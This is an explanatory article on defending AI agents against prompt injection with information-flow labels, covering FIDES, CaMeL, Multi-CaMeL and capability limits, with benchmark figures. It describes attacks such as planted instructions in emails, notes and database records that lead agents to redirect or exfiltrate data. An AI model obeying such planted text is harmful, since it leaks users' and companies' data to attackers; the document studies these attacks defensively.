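Voting can protect a fact that many documents state, but it can't be used to decide whether one email should be able to make the assistant send a message. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data by source and secrecy and using ordinary code to restrict where the data can go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that does this.

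Each piece of data can have a label that lists who may have written it and who may read it. If the system computes a new text *y* from *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, anyone who may have written one of them may have influenced *y*:

$$\mathrm{writers}(y)=\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{writers}(x_i) $$

Under the strict rule for summaries, only people who may read every input may read *y*. In a simpler version, the writer label is either trusted or untrusted, and a single untrusted input makes *y* untrusted.

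Code then checks two rules before each tool call. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. A text may go to a group only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The operator can use labels of this kind to decide the earlier case of "Always attach form B". If only the personnel department could have written the sentence, the operator can let the assistant act on it. If a supplier may have written it, the assistant can report it but not act on it. This works only if the label is correct. When an employee saves a supplier's file in a shared folder, the document system may record the employee as its author.

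A model's output may depend on anything in its context window, so once an ordinary assistant has read an untrusted email, all its later decisions are untrusted and the first rule forbids it to send anything. In 2023, Willison proposed a solution that uses two models, which he recalls in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A planner receives the user's request and can call tools. It never sees outside text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. The planner refers to that text only by a variable name, such as "summary 1".

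Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in the meeting notes, the quarantined model has to extract the address. An instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. Their system, CaMeL, closes the gap by combining the two models with labels that record where each value came from. The planner writes the whole plan as a short program before anything reads the notes. An interpreter then runs the program, keeps track of the labels, and won't send the document to an untrusted address without asking the user.

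FIDES uses the same separation, but its planner decides step by step. FIDES hides a retrieved value from the planner only if the value would make the planner's context less trusted or more secret.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee writes, "Summarise this supplier's email and send the summary to my manager." The table shows how a system like FIDES handles the request at each step. The manager's address comes from the company directory, which the operator trusts.

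| Step | What happens | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner reads the request | Trusted |
| 2 | A tool fetches the email and stores it as "email 1" | Untrusted |
| 3 | The quarantined model summarises "email 1", and the system stores the result as "summary 1" | Untrusted |
| 4 | The planner asks to send "summary 1" to the manager | Action and recipient trusted, content untrusted |
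| 5 | Code checks the rules, inserts the summary and sends it | |

The rule for this tool requires a trusted decision and a trusted recipient, but it allows untrusted content. If the email also contains an instruction to send a contract to an outside address, the quarantined model may follow it. But that model can only return text, and the planner never reads that text, so the contract is not sent.

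The rule about readers can still block the request. For their tests, Costa and colleagues assumed that only an email's sender and recipients may read it. Under that label, the manager could not receive a summary of an email addressed only to the employee. To allow this, the operator would have to state that all staff may read letters from suppliers, or let the employee make an exception.

Some requests depend on what the email says, for example "If the supplier asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar." The planner has to learn something about the email to carry them out. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's reply to "yes" or "no", which is too short to contain an instruction. An attacker can still choose the answer and so get a meeting added to the calendar, but cannot cause any other action. Ten such replies have 1,024 possible combinations, so a long series gives an attacker more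 influence. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, the tests of FIDES did not use this exception.

### How many useful tasks the rules block

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The table shows how many injections succeeded and, in the other columns, the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| System | Successful injections | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
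|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent without rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The average share of tasks completed across the four areas fell from 84% for the ordinary agent to 42% when the rules applied, and FIDES raised it to 50%. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

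The zero in the table shows only that the rules work when the labels are right, because the researchers labelled as untrusted every data field that an attack in the benchmark used. They also didn't count attacks that only changed the wording of a text, although in a RAG assistant such a change can be all the attacker wants.

Most of the failures with GPT-4o were an intended result of the rules. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to schedule a payment. The rules are designed to stop the agent from following instructions in a file, so they block the payment whether the bill is genuine or false.

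Other losses come from labels that spread too far. If the model reads ten emails and uses one, its answer still carries the labels of all ten. *Sightline* (2026) calls this "label creep" and reduces it by estimating which inputs influenced an output. Under a policy like that of FIDES, it blocked all 34 attack calls. But if the calls were independent trials, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. The protection is also no longer guaranteed for everything the model might do, because the estimate can be wrong.

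FIDES also doesn't prevent every leak. It controls which data the assistant sends, but not what an observer can infer from the assistant's actions. If the assistant writes to a supplier only when a secret budget exceeds a certain amount, the message reveals something about the budget even without mentioning it. Strict non-interference would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the assistant had read something confidential.

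### When one agent instructs another

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and the guarantee can be lost between them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. One searched a database, another sent messages, and the third coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but a record in the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

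The first agent and the coordinator followed their plans. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the planted instruction and sent the data out. The text had lost its "untrusted" label when it passed from one agent to the next.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. Code keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. The table shows attack success rates in 949 trials per model and setting.

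| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL, but a company that uses it may still need the extra protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and that large tests with adaptive attackers have broken every leading model tested. Multi-CaMeL's guarantee also covers new attacks, provided that the interpreter and the labels are correct.

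CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL reduce task completion less for better models. In a separate benchmark of professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

These tests used CaMeL without any rules about who may receive which data, so they measured whether planted text could add actions to the plan, not whether a permitted action could leak a secret. Writing such rules is a large part of the work. Willison cites the CaMeL researchers' warning that users have to specify and maintain the rules, and he doubts that most people can do this well.

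*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and that the language's flexible features make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter checks the rules only at each tool call. A plan can therefore carry out its first steps before a rule stops a later one.

A plan written in advance also suits some RAG tasks poorly. An assistant that searches several times often chooses its second query after reading the first results. If the planner isn't allowed to read those results, the quarantined model has to write the query. This is acceptable when searching the company's own files, but a query to a public search engine leaves the company, so the rule about readers has to apply to it too.

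### Limits on links, tools and sources

An operator can also restrict what the assistant is able to do, without tracking any labels. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, so its designs deliberately leave out some abilities.

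| Limit | Attack it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The application loads no outside images and shows no links that the model wrote | Theft through an image address, as in EchoLeak | Theft through text that the assistant writes where an attacker can read it |
| Tools can only read | Injected emails and payments, and the theft through a new calendar event in Gemini | Theft through tools that open web addresses |
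| Separate assistants handle outside and internal content | An outside email that directs the model to internal files | Outside text that staff have saved in internal folders |
| The user confirms each risky action | An unexpected message to a stranger | A harmful action that looks normal |

An application can block links by treating every address in the model's output as plain text. This works better than trying to recognise dangerous links, which is where Microsoft's filter failed in EchoLeak. To cite a source, the model writes only a number, and code replaces it with the address stored for that document. Since the address existed before the model read anything, nobody can add a secret to it. Whoever runs the linked website would learn at most that someone clicked.

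The list of servers from which the page may load images should include only servers that can't pass requests on to other servers. Microsoft's own services passed requests on in EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

A "read-only" tool that only opens web pages can still leak data, as happened in Rovo and the consumer version of Copilot. An operator should therefore judge a tool by what an outsider can observe when the assistant uses it. General network restrictions can also let data out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if a company lets its assistant send email at all, an injection can put sensitive data into a plausible message. The restriction therefore has to take the recipient and the content into account.

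Using separate assistants for private data and untrusted content removes the combination that theft requires. For example, one assistant handles outside mail and another handles contracts, and neither can read the other's material. But an employee then can't ask either assistant whether a supplier's new offer matches the existing contract. If she copies the offer into the contract assistant, any instructions in it have the same status as her own words, much as instructions passed between agents did in the work of Peters-Gill and colleagues.

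### Asking the user

A confirmation step leaves the decision to the user, who knows what she asked for. It works only if ordinary code writes the question and shows the actual recipient and content, because a planted passage can influence any description the model writes.

People also get used to approving requests. Suppose an assistant asks an employee for approval 40 times a day, or 10,000 times in a year of 250 working days. If only one of those requests is malicious, she will probably stop reading them. Willison mentions that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a fraudulent email when he was tired from travelling.

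Labels can reduce the number of confirmation prompts, and the employee is more likely to pay attention to prompts that appear rarely. In CaMeL, sending a message to the manager doesn't require confirmation because the recipient is already trusted, but sending one to an address found in an email does.

### False content in a permitted message

None of these restrictions ensures that a summary is accurate. In the example with the manager, the supplier can still instruct the quarantined model to leave out a price increase or return an empty summary. The supplier can also lie about the delivery date. The message then goes to the right person with every label correct, but its content is misleading.

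Costa and colleagues mention a stricter rule under which the content of a message must also be trusted. It would block the false summary, but also every accurate summary of a supplier's email. Voting doesn't help either, because there is only one email to summarise.

The operator can at least show the label to the reader. Because "summary 1" is labelled as coming from outside the company, code can add a line to the message that names the supplier's email as its only source. The model can't remove this line the way Copilot removed the references in EchoLeak, because the application adds it after the model has finished. The manager still has to decide whether to trust what the supplier says.
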